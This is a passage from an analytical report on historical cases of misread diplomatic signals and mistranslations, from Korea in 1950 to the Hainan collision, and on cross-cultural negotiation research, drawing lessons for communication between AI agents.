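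Invented numbers can illustrate the difference. Suppose an American official thinks there is a 20% chance that China means to fight. China would certainly send the warning if it meant to fight, and would send it nine times in ten if it were bluffing. After reading the warning, the official should raise the estimate only to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9), or about 22%. Now suppose that half of governments that mean to fight would already have troops over the border, compared with 5% of those that are bluffing. Finding such troops would raise the estimate from 20% to 71%, while looking carefully and finding none would lower it to 12%.

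The CIA kept returning to the lack of firm evidence of Chinese units in Korea. But China had a military reason to hide the evidence that might have made its warning credible. Its troops crossed the Yalu River at night to surprise the Americans, so the Americans could infer less from not seeing them than they supposed.

A receiver may also suspect that an index is staged. American intelligence had counted 210,000 Chinese troops in Manchuria by early September. James Wilkinson, the consul general in Hong Kong, wrote that any troops in Manchuria had been "planted for U.S. consumption", treating the deployment as another signal that a bluffing government could send. Jervis stressed that a sender can manipulate an index once it knows what the receiver is watching.

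Indices overlap with the costly signals in Fearon's models, since mobilising an army is expensive and hard to fake. But a government can reveal something through an index without meaning to communicate, as Britain did in the South Atlantic.

### A ship and the Falklands, 1982

Britain governed the Falkland Islands, and Argentina claimed them. In June 1981, the British government announced that, to save money, it would withdraw HMS *Endurance*, an ice patrol ship and its only regular naval presence in the area, after the coming season. The islanders immediately protested in a telegram to the Foreign Office, deploring the decision "in the strongest terms", according to the Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *Falklands*. The foreign secretary, Lord Carrington, had already told the defence secretary that both the islanders and Argentina would see the withdrawal as a weakening of Britain's commitment.

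He was right about Argentina. In September a British intelligence report quoted an Argentine diplomat in London as saying that his government saw the decision as a deliberate political gesture. The diplomat did not accept that a tight budget explained it, because the consequences for the islands were too serious.

The four questions fit this case badly because Britain was announcing a spending decision to a domestic audience, not sending Argentina a message. Argentina was wrong to see a deliberate gesture, but the decision was still an index, since a government that withdraws its only ship in the area probably gives the islands a low priority. Argentina could reasonably infer that much, but not that Britain would accept an invasion. Britain sent a fleet to recover the islands.

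Argentina landed troops on 2 April 1982. A committee under Lord Franks later judged that the government had been unwise to announce the withdrawal of *Endurance*. But according to Hansard, the new foreign secretary, Francis Pym, told Parliament that the committee had unanimously found that nobody could have foreseen the invasion on that date. Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher pointed out that the ship was still on station when Argentina invaded.

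The timing also suggests that the withdrawal was not decisive. If the Argentine junta had been relying on the ship's departure, it could have waited a few weeks for it. In March, Argentine scrap workers landed without permission on the British island of South Georgia, and Britain sent *Endurance* there with marines. Lawrence Freedman, Britain's official historian of the war, and others argue that the junta brought its plans forward because it feared that reinforcements would follow. If so, the junta took the planned withdrawal of *Endurance* as a sign that Britain was losing interest, and later took the ship's dispatch as a sign that Argentina was running out of time, though Britain intended neither message. Historians also give weight to deadlocked negotiations and to the junta's need for a success at home, and no surviving record shows how much each factor mattered.

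Korea is an earlier example of an omission that others took as a sign. In January 1950, Acheson publicly described an American defence perimeter in the western Pacific that left out Korea. The Wilson Center's *Chinese and American Misjudgment* argues that this led Stalin and Mao to misjudge how the United States would respond, and notes that later that month Stalin approved North Korea's plan to use force. As with *Endurance*, Acheson was setting out priorities for one audience while another was looking for signs that it could act.

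### Glaspie's meeting with Saddam Hussein, July 1990

In July 1990, Iraq moved troops to its border with Kuwait during a dispute over oil, debt and territory. On 25 July, President Saddam Hussein summoned the American ambassador, April Glaspie. Eight days later he invaded Kuwait, and critics said she had given him a "green light".

Two accounts of the meeting exist. One, the *New York Times*' *Excerpts From Iraqi Document on Meeting with U.S. Envoy* (1990), is a translation of what Iraqi officials called a transcript, and the State Department declined to comment on its accuracy. In it, Glaspie says the United States has "no opinion on the Arab-Arab conflicts", citing the border disagreement with Kuwait as an example. The other account, Glaspie's own cable, contains much the same statement, so Iraq did not invent it.

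According to Cole (2011), in *Glaspie Memo Vindicates Her, Shows Saddam's Thinking*, the cable also shows that Glaspie pressed Saddam on the meaning of the troop build-up and mentioned President George H. W. Bush's strong desire for peace in the region. She asked whether it was not reasonable for the United States to be concerned when Iraq was publicly calling Kuwait's actions aggression. Cole concludes that the cable clears her. That is fair as to her intent, since having no view on where a border runs is different from having no view on an invasion. But neither account contains a threat to use force, and in 1991 some senators complained that the conversation in the cable was much milder than the one she had described when they questioned her.

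It is harder to establish whether Saddam misunderstood Glaspie. He could have taken neutrality about the border as neutrality about the whole dispute, which would be a mismatch of scope. However, his foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, who was at the meeting, later told the American broadcaster PBS that Glaspie had said nothing unusual and that it was nonsense to suppose Iraq had expected no American retaliation. Aziz had reasons to present his government as clear-sighted, so his account is not conclusive, but it is evidence against the simple explanation that one sentence caused the war.

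Glaspie may have misjudged Saddam more seriously than he misjudged her. He told her that nothing would happen before Iraq and Kuwait met for talks, but made no firm promise about what he would do if the talks failed. The Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *Gulf War* lists her cable as "Saddam's message of friendship to George Bush". The talks broke down on 1 August, and Iraq invaded the next day. In ADST's *A Bum Rap for April Glaspie* (2016), an American diplomat recalls that Washington then told Iraq it had acted inconsistently with the commitments Saddam had made to Glaspie. American officials had apparently taken Saddam's conditional assurance as a broader one.

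### The warnings that worked

All four cases are famous because a war followed. If a government understands a warning and stops, there may be no crisis to investigate, so a collection of wars exaggerates how often governments misread each other. Suppose governments send 200 warnings and misread 20 of them. War follows 10 of the misread warnings and 9 of the other 180. A historian who studies only the 19 wars will find a misreading behind just over half of them, although governments misread only one warning in ten. The historian will also miss the 10 misread warnings that did not lead to war.

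In April 1965, as American forces were entering the war in South Vietnam, Zhou asked President Ayub Khan of Pakistan to take a Chinese warning to Washington. President Lyndon Johnson then postponed Ayub's visit, so the warning did not get through that way. At the end of May, the Chinese foreign minister gave it to the British chargé d'affaires in Beijing, who passed it on. In it, China said that it would not provoke a war with the United States, that it meant what it said, and that if the Americans bombed China, the war that followed would have no limits.

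China also sent engineering and anti-aircraft troops to North Vietnam. Whiting, who then analysed intelligence on East Asia for the State Department, later argued that China let the Americans detect them. The deployment therefore gave the Americans an index to go with the warning, whereas in 1950 China had concealed its troops. The United States bombed North Vietnam but did not invade it, and avoided a war with China like the one in Korea.

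American officials had good reason to take China more seriously after 1950, so the case cannot show that the choice of channel or the visible troops made the difference. They may also have had other reasons not to invade. China used similar language before both wars, but the Americans found it more persuasive the second time because they knew what had followed the first warning. A record of carrying out threats can therefore make the meaning of a phrase such as "cannot stand idly by" more definite and the threat more credible.

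### What could carry over to AI agents

In most of these cases, better definitions would have changed little. Lichnowsky's telegram was clear, and the Americans received a more precise version of Zhou's message than the published Chinese text. Two AI agents could share a complete dictionary and still fail in the same way if one wrongly assumed the other was bluffing. An agent from one firm might treat a rival's agent as a mouthpiece for its developer, much as American officials treated China as an instrument of the Soviet Union. It might also judge what the rival stands to lose by what it would lose itself.

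An even closer parallel is probably the way both governments and AI agents infer messages from actions. Anthropic's three coding agents mistook the side effects of one another's orders for hostility, and Argentina took a British budget cut as a gesture. Software agents often change prices, permissions or spending limits for internal reasons, and another agent that sees the change may read it as a message. Briefly stating the reason would help, though the Argentine diplomat had heard Britain's explanation and did not believe it.

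An agent that summarises a message for another can make it sound stronger, as Panikkar may have done, or lose a condition such as the exception for South Korean troops. Sending the original words with the summary would let the receiver compare them. Truman had approved the crossing before Zhou spoke, and an agent that has already started to carry out a plan may record a new warning without reconsidering the plan. Its designers can require it to stop and check whether the warning would have changed the original decision.

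Indices may be harder to find among AI agents than among states. Moving an army takes weeks and leaves traces that a satellite or spy can find, but an agent can produce a convincing stock report or activity log in seconds. A receiver should give such a record much weight only if it comes from a source the sender cannot alter, such as bank records or a shared ledger.

Other features of these cases depended on human institutions. Grey spoke for a divided Cabinet, American leaders thought their country's prestige was at stake in Korea, and the Argentine junta wanted support at home. Agents have no careers or voters, although the firms that instruct them may face similar pressures. Like Grey, an agent may also speak before its firm has approved what it says. A receiver would need to know the limits of the agent's authority to judge how much the warning commits the firm.

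## Translation errors with strategic consequences

A translator often has to choose among meanings that the original left open, or decide how forceful a phrase should sound. Most of the diplomatic disasters that translation textbooks blame on a single wrong word depended less on that word than the textbooks suggest. The strongest example of a translation error with disastrous results is a treaty between Italy and Ethiopia.

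### Article 17 of the Treaty of Wuchale

Menelik II, the new emperor of Ethiopia, and the Italian envoy, Count Pietro Antonelli, signed a treaty of friendship and trade in Italian and Amharic on 2 May 1889. In the Italian version of Article 17, the emperor "consents to avail himself" of the Italian government in all his dealings with other powers. In the Amharic version, "it shall be possible for him" to communicate with the kings of Europe with Italy's help. The Italian text committed Menelik to conduct his foreign relations through Italy, while the Amharic text made Italy's help optional. Another clause stated that the two versions agreed perfectly and had equal authority.

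In October 1889, Italy told the other powers that Ethiopia was now its protectorate, a state whose foreign relations it controlled, and most of them accepted this. Menelik kept writing to European rulers directly. Early in 1890 he asked Antonelli whether he was supposed to go through the Italian government out of friendship or obligation. By Antonelli's later account, he answered that it was out of friendship and regard, and that Menelik could otherwise do as he wished. Menelik had asked the right question, but the answer matched the Amharic text and contradicted what Italy was telling Europe. Menelik discovered the discrepancy that summer, largely through letters from Britain and Germany, including one in which Kaiser Wilhelm II wrote that the Italian government would give Menelik's wishes sympathetic consideration.

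The historian Sven Rubenson, in *The Protectorate Paragraph of the Wichalē Treaty* (1964), blames Antonelli for the discrepancy. Antonelli had worded the Italian draft himself and knew some Amharic. An 1883 treaty had already offered to let Menelik send his letters through Italian officials, and the Amharic text of 1889 kept its formula, changing only "you" to "him". The Italian text turned the offer into an obligation. Older Italian accounts blamed Menelik's interpreter, Yosef, or accused Menelik of bad faith. But Count Augusto Salimbeni, an Italian envoy who had tried to blame Yosef, wrote privately that Yosef's explanation had silenced him, and that he now saw how to get such a treaty, by putting what Italy wanted in one text and what Menelik wanted in the other.

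Carlo Giglio disputed this account in 1965, arguing that the protectorate was legally valid whatever the status of Article 17. Rubenson's reply, *Professor Giglio, Antonelli and Article XVII of the Treaty of Wichalē* (1966), rejected that argument but left open whether Antonelli had meant to create the confusion. If he had, the difference was a deception rather than a translation error, though Menelik misunderstood his position either way.

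By January 1891, well before the war, each side knew what the other meant, but they still disagreed. The Italian prime minister, Francesco Crispi, had made Menelik's explicit acceptance of Italian representation a condition for settling the border. That month, Menelik offered to keep Article 17 as it stood in Amharic or to drop it without a replacement. He renounced the treaty in 1893, Italy invaded in 1895, and Ethiopia defeated the Italian army at Adwa in March 1896. The two texts had given Italy a claim that other governments recognised, which probably made the claim harder to give up. But Italy could have ended the dispute by accepting either of Menelik's proposals, so much of the blame must fall on its ambitions in Ethiopia.

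### Suzuki's "mokusatsu"

On 26 July 1945, the United States, Britain and China issued the Potsdam Declaration, which called on Japan to surrender unconditionally or face "prompt and utter destruction". Two days later, Prime Minister Kantaro Suzuki told reporters that his government would *mokusatsu* the declaration. The word combines the characters for "silence" and "kill". American monitors translated it as "ignore it entirely", and on 6 August the United States dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima.

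Kazuo Kawai, a historian at Stanford, argued in 1950 that Suzuki had meant only to withhold comment, and that a correct translation would have prevented the bombing. Harry Rosenbluh, a linguist at the US National Security Agency, repeated the story in *Mokusatsu*, a 1968 essay for his colleagues. He accused the unknown translator of "a horrible disservice" for not telling readers that the word had two meanings.

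*Hiroshima, Mokusatsu and Alleged Mistranslations* (Naimushin, 2021) calls this a myth, and its best evidence is the rest of Suzuki's answer. In the American translation, the State Department's *Press Conference Statement by Prime Minister Suzuki*, Suzuki dismisses the declaration as a "rehash" without important value and says Japan will "resolutely fight for the successful conclusion of this war". The answer is still a refusal if "ignore" is changed to "withhold comment on".

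The timing also counts against Kawai. Japan's Domei news agency reported on 27 July, before Suzuki spoke, that the government would ignore the declaration and fight to the end. On 25 July, the day before the declaration, the American army had issued its order to use the bomb, and only Japan's acceptance of the declaration was likely to stop it.

Even the dictionary evidence is weaker than it looks. Rosenbluh opened his essay with an entry that includes "remain in a wise and masterly inactivity", but according to Naimushin, the dictionary added that sense in 1954. The 1918 and 1931 editions gave only "take no notice of, ignore" and "treat with silent contempt", so Rosenbluh was judging a wartime translator by a definition that the standard dictionary did not yet contain.

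One piece of evidence favours a milder reading. Saiji Hasegawa, who translated the statement for Domei and also chose "ignore", remembered Suzuki answering "no comment". He later said he should have used that phrase, but that nobody in Japan knew the expression then. He more likely meant the English phrase, since Japanese newspapers had printed *mokusatsu* on the morning of the statement, though Naimushin takes him to mean that *mokusatsu* was unfamiliar.

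Suzuki may therefore have intended something softer than contempt, but a softer translation would probably have made little difference. The Americans were reading Japanese diplomatic telegrams, and one from 12 July stated that Japan would fight on as long as the Allies insisted on unconditional surrender. An explicit request for more time might conceivably have changed American plans, but Suzuki did not make one, so no translator could have conveyed it.

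### Sato's promise on textiles

President Richard Nixon had promised voters in the American South that he would protect their textile industry. In November 1969, he pressed Japan's prime minister, Eisaku Sato, to limit textile exports. In the usual story, Sato replied *zensho shimasu*, roughly "I will take appropriate measures", which Japanese politicians can say without promising anything. The interpreter made it sound like a commitment, and Nixon felt betrayed when nothing happened.

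The English wording of the story varies between sources. The American Translators Association's *ATA59 JLD Session Summary 1* (2018) records a talk that gives "I will take care of it" as the mistranslation and "I will do my best" as one suggested correction. But in Hinoki (2016), *New Perspective on a Legend of Prime Minister Sato's Remark*, "I will do my best" is the translation that supposedly misled Nixon. Hinoki compared the declassified Japanese and English records and found that Sato never said *zensho shimasu*, though his other remarks may have affected how Nixon understood the promise.

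Other documents suggest that Nixon understood him well enough. Before the meeting, Nixon received the State Department's *Briefing Paper Prepared for President Nixon*, which set out what Sato would propose. In the proposal, Sato "holds himself personally responsible" for a comprehensive agreement, with the details to be settled by the end of the year. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, attached a note that the section on textiles "has been pre-arranged with Prime Minister Sato".

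Ishii (2010), in *第2次日米繊維紛争*, a history of the dispute, concludes that Sato clearly promised textile limits by the end of the year and shook Nixon's hand on it. Nixon had just agreed to return Okinawa to Japan, and Sato kept the promise secret at home partly to counter talk that he had traded textile concessions for the islands. His trade minister was uncooperative, and the deadline passed. The Japan Times' *Sato eyed secret talks to resolve U.S. textiles row* (2011) reports that by March 1970 Sato was telling a diplomat to find "a way of sneaking off behind the scenes" with Kissinger. The two countries did not reach an agreement until October 1971.

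Sato had made a promise he could not keep, and different wording would not have solved that. The legend survives perhaps because it blames only the interpreter. The political scientist Chalmers Johnson, whom Naimushin quotes on *mokusatsu*, wrote of a tendency to "take refuge in alleged mistranslations". A firm whose agent has broken a commitment would be tempted to do the same, and the other firm could not refute the excuse without a record of the original words.

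### The letter to China after the Hainan collision

On 1 April 2001, an American surveillance aircraft and a Chinese fighter collided over the South China Sea. The Chinese pilot, Wang Wei, disappeared, and the damaged American aircraft landed on the Chinese island of Hainan without permission. China detained the 24 American crew members and demanded an apology. The United States refused to apologise because it denied wrongdoing.

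On 11 April, the American ambassador delivered a letter saying that the United States was "very sorry" for the loss suffered by the Chinese people and Wang's family, and "very sorry" that the aircraft had entered Chinese airspace and landed without verbal clearance. In English, people say "sorry" both to apologise and to express sympathy. American officials described the letter as an expression of regret. Chinese state media used the phrase *shenbiao qianyi*, which readers would normally take as a deep apology, and China released the crew.

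The two governments described the letter differently to their publics, but the negotiators were not confused. Each government knew the other would do this, and a more exact translation could have reopened the quarrel. Both probably wanted a settlement already, and the ambiguity made it easier to reach.

This worked because the letter closed an incident, and nothing afterward depended on what "sorry" meant. Article 17 was a rule for future conduct, so the two readings were bound to conflict the first time Menelik wrote to another ruler. For the same reason, two trading agents could leave the blame for a late delivery vague, but they would need to agree on how many sacks to send next month.

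### A greeting that Facebook turned into a threat

In October 2017, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian building worker over a photograph he had posted on Facebook. It showed him beside a bulldozer at a West Bank settlement, with an Arabic caption meaning "good morning". Facebook's automatic translation software translated this as "attack them" in Hebrew and "hurt them" in English. The Israeli newspaper *Haaretz* reported that no Arabic-speaking officer had read the post before the arrest. Police released the man after several hours, and Facebook apologised.

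The causal link is clearer here than in any of the diplomatic cases, because the police acted on the translation and released him once they understood the mistake. Attackers had used vehicles, including bulldozers, against Israelis, so the photograph made the error more convincing. In the flour case, an apparent order for forty tonnes also made an apparent threat more plausible. The translation system is long out of date, so the arrest is poor evidence of how often current models make such mistakes.

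### Whether language models keep the force of a message

There is little direct evidence on whether today's language models preserve obligation, politeness and force when they translate. Two recent studies examine how models handle words of obligation, but neither tests translation. One of them, *The Deontic Gap* (2026), found fewer positive words of obligation in AI-generated text than in comparable human writing in every comparison it made, though the size of the gap varied by word. A model with the same tendency when translating might soften "must" to "should" or leave it out, but having a source sentence to follow could remove much of the effect.

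*Deontological Keyword Bias* (2025) found that words such as "must" and "have to" bias models' judgments of whether somebody has an obligation. The researchers tried replacing these words with weaker ones such as "recommend" and "suggest", but concluded that this was not enough to correct the bias and might weaken the force of the original sentence. A receiving model could therefore give too much weight to a "must" wrongly introduced in translation, even if the rest of the message described a choice.

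Some models' responses shifted when researchers prompted them in German or Chinese instead of English. This also suggests caution, though it does not show how accurately those models translate.

A direct test could start with sentences that differ only in force, such as "you may deliver on Friday", "please deliver on Friday" and "you must deliver on Friday". A model would translate them, and readers of the target language would judge whether the recipient was free to refuse. The results should count translations that strengthen a message separately from those that weaken it, because the two kinds of error can cancel out in an average.

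### The choice that the reader cannot see

Rosenbluh was probably wrong about Hiroshima, but he was right that someone who has only a translation has no way of knowing that the original contained an ambiguous word. His invented example is a report that a Cuban farmer has "placed a bomb" near an American naval base, when the same Spanish words could mean "installed a pump". The English sentence is clear, so nobody has a reason to query it.

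Translation can also remove detail. Rosenbluh had seen colleagues write "aircraft" where the original specified a helicopter or a bomber, and in some documents he could not tell whether there was one aircraft or several. Sometimes the translator chooses how hostile a speaker will sound. In *Dancing on Ropes* (2021), the translator Anna Aslanyan discusses an Iranian slogan that literally means "Death to America" but makes more sense to her as "Down with America". A receiver trying to tell a threat from ordinary rhetoric would get quite different evidence from the two versions.

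An agent built on a language model can read an Arabic message and act on it in English without a separate translator. It still has to decide what the message means, but it leaves no translation for anyone to check.

In back-translation, someone translates a translated message back into its original language, ideally without first seeing the original, and then compares the two. This catches some errors but not all.

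| Original and translation | What translating it back would reveal | What the original alongside would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Amharic "it shall be possible", Italian "consents" | An option has become a commitment | The same, to a reader of Amharic |
| Arabic greeting, Hebrew "attack them" | Very probably, that the greeting has gone | The same, to a reader of Arabic |
| *Mokusatsu*, "ignore" | Perhaps nothing, since "ignore" can become *mokusatsu* again | That the word has other possible senses |
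| "Stand at the door and knock", translated literally | Nothing | Nothing, unless the reader knows the local custom |

The last row comes from a Bible translation that Rosenbluh describes. In the part of Africa where a missionary was working, only thieves knocked on doors, while honest visitors called out the name of the person inside. The translator therefore wrote "stand at the door and call". A literal "knock" would have passed back-translation even though it presented the speaker as a thief, while the better version would have failed.

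Back-translation is also less reliable when the same model translates in both directions. If the model always pairs a mild word in one language with a harsh word in the other, the back-translation will match the original even though the recipient reads the harsh word. A second model from another developer is more likely to expose the error, though models trained on similar text may share it.

Sending the original with the translation lets the receiver compare the two, or ask the sender about a word with several senses. This is more useful to many AI agents than it was to officials who could not read Japanese. A translator can also attach a short note, such as "this could mean either a request or an order," when the choice affects what the receiver should do. Such a note could prevent a wrong response, though notes on every word would be useless.

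None of this determines which version binds the parties if they still disagree. The Treaty of Wuchale gave both texts equal authority on the assumption that they matched, so it provided no way to settle the dispute when they did not. Under Menelik's 1897 treaty with Britain, a French translation that both sides had accepted would decide the matter if the English and Amharic texts diverged.

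## Studies of negotiation across cultures

A faithful translation keeps what a speaker says, but speakers differ in how much they leave unsaid. In *Beyond Culture* (1976), the American anthropologist Edward T. Hall called a message high-context when most of its information lies in the setting or in what the listener already knows, and low-context when most of it is in the words. He contrasted twins who grew up together and need few words with two lawyers in a courtroom who have to state everything explicitly. High-context speech works well when the parties have enough common ground.

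Hall also placed cultures on this scale, with Japan towards the high end and Germany and Switzerland towards the low end. If a customer asks for flour by the 5th, a high-context supplier might answer "That may be a little difficult" and expect the customer to recognise a refusal. A low-context customer may think that delivery is possible with some effort, and wait for the flour. Conversely, a high-context reader may take a plain "No" as a sign that the sender wants to end the relationship, because a milder phrase was available.

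Raymond Cohen, an Israeli scholar of international relations, applied the contrast to diplomacy in *Negotiating Across Cultures* (1991), which examines American negotiations with Japan, China, Egypt, India and Mexico. He argued that Americans tend to treat a negotiation as a problem to solve and expect clear answers, while officials from high-context cultures pay more attention to the relationship and avoid refusing outright. The records do not support the usual version of the story of Sato's promise to Nixon, which seems to fit this pattern.

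Middle East Quarterly's *Culture Gets in the Way* (1994) blamed culture for the slow progress of talks between Syria and Israel. After three years and eleven rounds, the two sides were still at a preliminary stage, although both wanted a settlement and knew roughly what they would have to give up. They never signed a treaty, and in 2000 the talks broke down largely over who would control the shore of the Sea of Galilee. In cases like this, it is very hard to tell a difference in style from a conflict of interest. Experiments can separate the two by giving every pair of negotiators the same interests.

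### What mixed pairs fail to find

Researchers often score a negotiation by its joint gains, the total value of the agreement to both sides. Suppose the bakery chain values early delivery at 60 points and late payment at 20, while the supplier values early payment at 60 and late delivery at 20. Each gets 40 points if they split the difference on both issues, but 60 if the supplier delivers early and the chain pays early. To find the better agreement, they have to learn which issue matters more to the other side.

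Brett and Okumura (1998), in *Inter and Intra-Cultural Negotiation*, compared simulated negotiations by 47 American pairs, 18 Japanese pairs and 30 mixed pairs. The mixed pairs had lower joint gains. They understood each other's priorities less well and were less likely to notice an issue on which both sides wanted the same thing. When they had information about priorities, they made less use of it. Yao and colleagues' language models had a similar difficulty in the resource game.

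The experiment does not show that differences in directness caused the loss. Mixed pairs have to use a common language, so at least one negotiator was probably using a foreign one, and that alone could make it harder to learn what the other side wants.

Adair, Okumura and Brett (2001), in *Negotiation behavior when cultures collide*, coded transcripts of American and Japanese managers negotiating a task in which both sides could gain by trading one issue for another. The Americans exchanged information directly and avoided trying to influence the other side, whether their partner was American or Japanese. The Japanese managers were indirect and made more attempts at influence with one another, but adapted when they negotiated with Americans. How a negotiator behaves with compatriots therefore does not reliably predict how they will behave with a foreigner.

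Nationality also turned out to be a rough substitute for more specific norms. In *Culture and negotiation strategy*, Adair, Brett and colleagues measured five values and norms in France, Russia, Japan, Hong Kong, Brazil and the United States, and reported that only norms about sharing information were directly related to joint gains.

### When anger wins concessions

In February 1994, President Bill Clinton pressed the Japanese prime minister, Morihiro Hosokawa, to open several of Japan's markets. Hosokawa urged him to "abandon threats and anger", and hours of heated talks ended without an agreement. The two governments disagreed about trade as well as manners, so the meeting is weak evidence that Clinton's anger caused the talks to fail.

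Three experiments at a university in the western United States tested the effect of anger more directly. In the first, 63 European American students and 67 Asian and Asian American students imagined selling technical equipment to a client who kept demanding a warranty. The client's words were the same for everyone, but half the students saw them with exclamation marks and read that the client spoke "in an angry tone". Anger made the European American students more willing to include the warranty and the Asian and Asian American students less willing.

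In the second experiment, 155 students negotiated by computer over the price, warranty and service contract for mobile phones. Better terms improved their chances of winning a cash prize. Their partner was a program that made the same series of offers to everyone, but for half the students it added remarks such as "This offer makes me really angry". Again, the European Americans conceded more when the program expressed anger, and the Asian and Asian American students conceded less.

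Both groups rated the angry partner as equally angry, so they had not misread the emotion. They differed over whether anger was an acceptable way to bargain. In the third experiment, all 182 students faced the angry partner, but the researchers told some beforehand that expressing anger was normal and acceptable in negotiations, and others that it was unacceptable. Asian and Asian American students who were told it was acceptable conceded about as much as European Americans usually did, while European Americans who were told it was unacceptable conceded about as little as the other group usually did.

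One short instruction was enough to remove the difference between the groups. The differences were also modest. The combined effect of anger and cultural background explained roughly 7% or 8% of the variation in concessions in the first two experiments. All the participants were students at an American university, and those in the Asian and Asian American group came from countries as different as China and Indonesia.

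Two of the researchers then varied the angry person's background. In *Not all anger is created equal*, Adam and Shirako (2013) found that people cooperated more with an angry East Asian partner than with an angry European American one, because they assumed that East Asians rarely show emotion. Taking rare anger more seriously makes sense, but these negotiators judged its rarity from a stereotype, with no record of the partner's behaviour. They could therefore have misjudged the strength of the signal even though they recognised it as anger.

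### James Baker's calm voice

A much-repeated story blames the Gulf War on Iraq mistaking a calm warning for weakness. On 9 January 1991, six days before the United Nations deadline for Iraq to leave Kuwait, US secretary of state James Baker met Iraqi foreign minister Tariq Aziz in Geneva. *Culture in the Mediation of International Disputes* (Carnevale and Choi, 2000) recounts that Baker said in his usual calm manner that the United States would attack if Iraq did not withdraw, and that Saddam Hussein's half-brother, who was present, reported to Baghdad that the Americans "will not attack. They are weak." The psychologist Harry Triandis suggested that the outcome might have been entirely different if Baker had shouted and pounded the table.

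Carnevale and Choi's only source for the story is a 1994 book by Triandis, and nobody appears to have published a recording or transcript of the half-brother's report. The half-brother, Barzan al-Tikriti, was Iraq's envoy in Geneva. Some of his correspondence with Baghdad is available as *Letters from Barzan Al‐Tikriti to Saddam Hussein about Iraqi Officials in Geneva*. The letters, from March 1990 and March 1991, discuss two officials whose loyalty he doubted and approaches from Israel, but do not mention the meeting with Baker. The omission counts only slightly against the story, because he could have reported by telephone.

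The participants' accounts are harder to reconcile with it. In Frontline's *Voices in the Storm*, a radio programme made five years later, Aziz recalls reading a copy of a letter from President Bush to Saddam, telling Baker it was "a letter of threat" and refusing to take it to Baghdad. He also says Iraq expected war whatever it did. His hindsight may again be self-serving, but an American official who was there also remembers him refusing the letter and objecting to its language.

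Recordings from Baghdad are better evidence, because Saddam's government made them at the time. *A Survey of Saddam's Audio Files 1978–2001* (Woods, Palkki and colleagues, 2010) translates a conversation from early January in which Saddam speaks of "the coming battle" and considers sending ships to Iran to save them from the first bombardment. On 13 January, four days after the Geneva meeting, he and his officials discussed when to blow up oil installations. The Wilson Center archived a meeting from two days later as *Saddam Hussein and the Revolutionary Command Council Discussing the Iraqi Invasion* (1991). The full title includes the archivists' phrase "the Expected US Attack".

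According to Woods and colleagues, Iraqi leaders still believed in late February that Iraq could win because the United States was unwilling to accept heavy casualties. That belief was about how long the Americans would fight, so the leaders could have held it and still expected an attack.

Baker's tone was also only part of the message. Bush had put the threat in writing, and Baker repeated in public that Iraq would have to withdraw or be expelled by force. In the Los Angeles Times' *Baker Text* (1991), Baker says he went to Geneva "to communicate" and not to negotiate. Barzan may well have made the remark attributed to him, but it evidently did not persuade Saddam that he was safe. A designer who believed the story might make an agent's warnings sound angrier, which could make some recipients less willing to comply.

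### Tone in email

Software agents usually exchange text, so they have no tone of voice to interpret. In *Egocentrism over e-mail*, Kruger, Epley and colleagues (2005) tested how well people convey tone in writing. In one experiment, students sent each other short statements by email or by voice, some serious and some sarcastic, and the recipients had to say which were which. With either method, senders expected recipients to be right about 78% of the time. Recipients were right about 73% of the time when they heard the statements, but only 56% when they read them.

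Guessing would have produced a score of 50%. A reader who recognised the tone of 12% of the statements and guessed the rest would score 56%, so the emails conveyed very little about tone. Differences between national cultures cannot explain the result, because the senders and recipients were students at the same university.

Kruger and colleagues attribute the overconfidence to egocentrism, the difficulty of setting aside one's own point of view. A person writing a sarcastic sentence "hears" the sarcasm and forgets that the reader will not. Senders became less overconfident when the researchers had them read their statements aloud in a tone other than the one they intended.

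In *The closeness-communication bias*, Savitsky, Keysar and colleagues (2010) asked people to convey a particular meaning with an ambiguous phrase. Speakers overestimated their success more with a friend or spouse than with a stranger. The researchers think that people keep track of a stranger's different point of view because they know they have to, but make less effort to do so with someone close.

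### Whether Hall's categories hold up

Hall's definition is useful for describing messages, but his ranking of countries has drawn criticism. In a 2008 review of research on business communication, Peter Cardon objected that Hall had not explained how he measured context when he ranked them, although many later writers relied on the ranking. A researcher who classifies a negotiator as high-context because she is Japanese, and then explains her silence by her high-context culture, has not measured anything about her.

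National types also hide variation within a country. The twins and lawyers in Hall's examples could all be American. An engineer in Tokyo may write blunter messages than a diplomat in Washington, and both may be blunter with colleagues than with customers.

The working paper *Culture and Negotiation* defends using nations as the unit of study. It argues that a country's borders are also the borders of its political, economic and social institutions, which both reflect and shape its people's values and norms. This is a good reason to compare groups by nationality, and a difference between group averages may well be real, but it does not justify predicting what one person means by a phrase from their nationality. The anger experiments suggest a better method. Researchers identified a specific norm and changed it, and the groups then behaved alike.

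### Style in language models

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have compared how directly models from different developers refuse, request or disagree while keeping the task and language the same. There is good evidence that their styles differ more generally. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to tell whether a text was written by ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini or DeepSeek. It was right 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Many of the differences remained after another model rewrote or translated the texts. But a classifier can identify a model by the words it uses most often or the way it organises an answer, and these differences don't necessarily mislead a reader.

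The language of the prompt can change the attitudes a model expresses. In *Cultural tendencies in generative AI*, Lu, Song and Zhang (2025) gave GPT and the Chinese model ERNIE psychological tests in Chinese and English. When tested in Chinese, both models put more weight on relationships and on the context of events than they did in English. Those tests did not measure directness either. Tang and colleagues found that the probability a model assigned to "we doubt" depended heavily on the prompt language, which is more relevant to directness but concerns one expression in older models.

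The effect of training language is harder to isolate because an American and a Chinese model also differ in developer, data and later training. A fair test would further train copies of one model on business letters in different languages, then have each copy refuse the same order in English.

An important similarity with culture is that an agent may have learned a norm from its training or instructions that its partner does not share. The comparison is weaker in other respects, because people usually grow up with one set of habits, while a large model is trained on text from many cultures and can write in several styles. Its operator can also change its style with a sentence, much as the researchers changed the students' response to anger. Labeling models "direct" or "indirect" by developer would therefore repeat the mistake of assigning styles to people by nationality. Moreover, pairs of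 different models do not consistently do worse than matched pairs.

Because agents are trained on much of the same text, most of them probably know that "That may be a little difficult" can be a refusal. They still have to decide whether a particular sender means it as one, and the email experiment shows that even people with similar backgrounds can judge a sender's meaning badly. A shared background could also make agents check their interpretations less, as it does with friends and spouses, although nobody seems to have tested this in agents.

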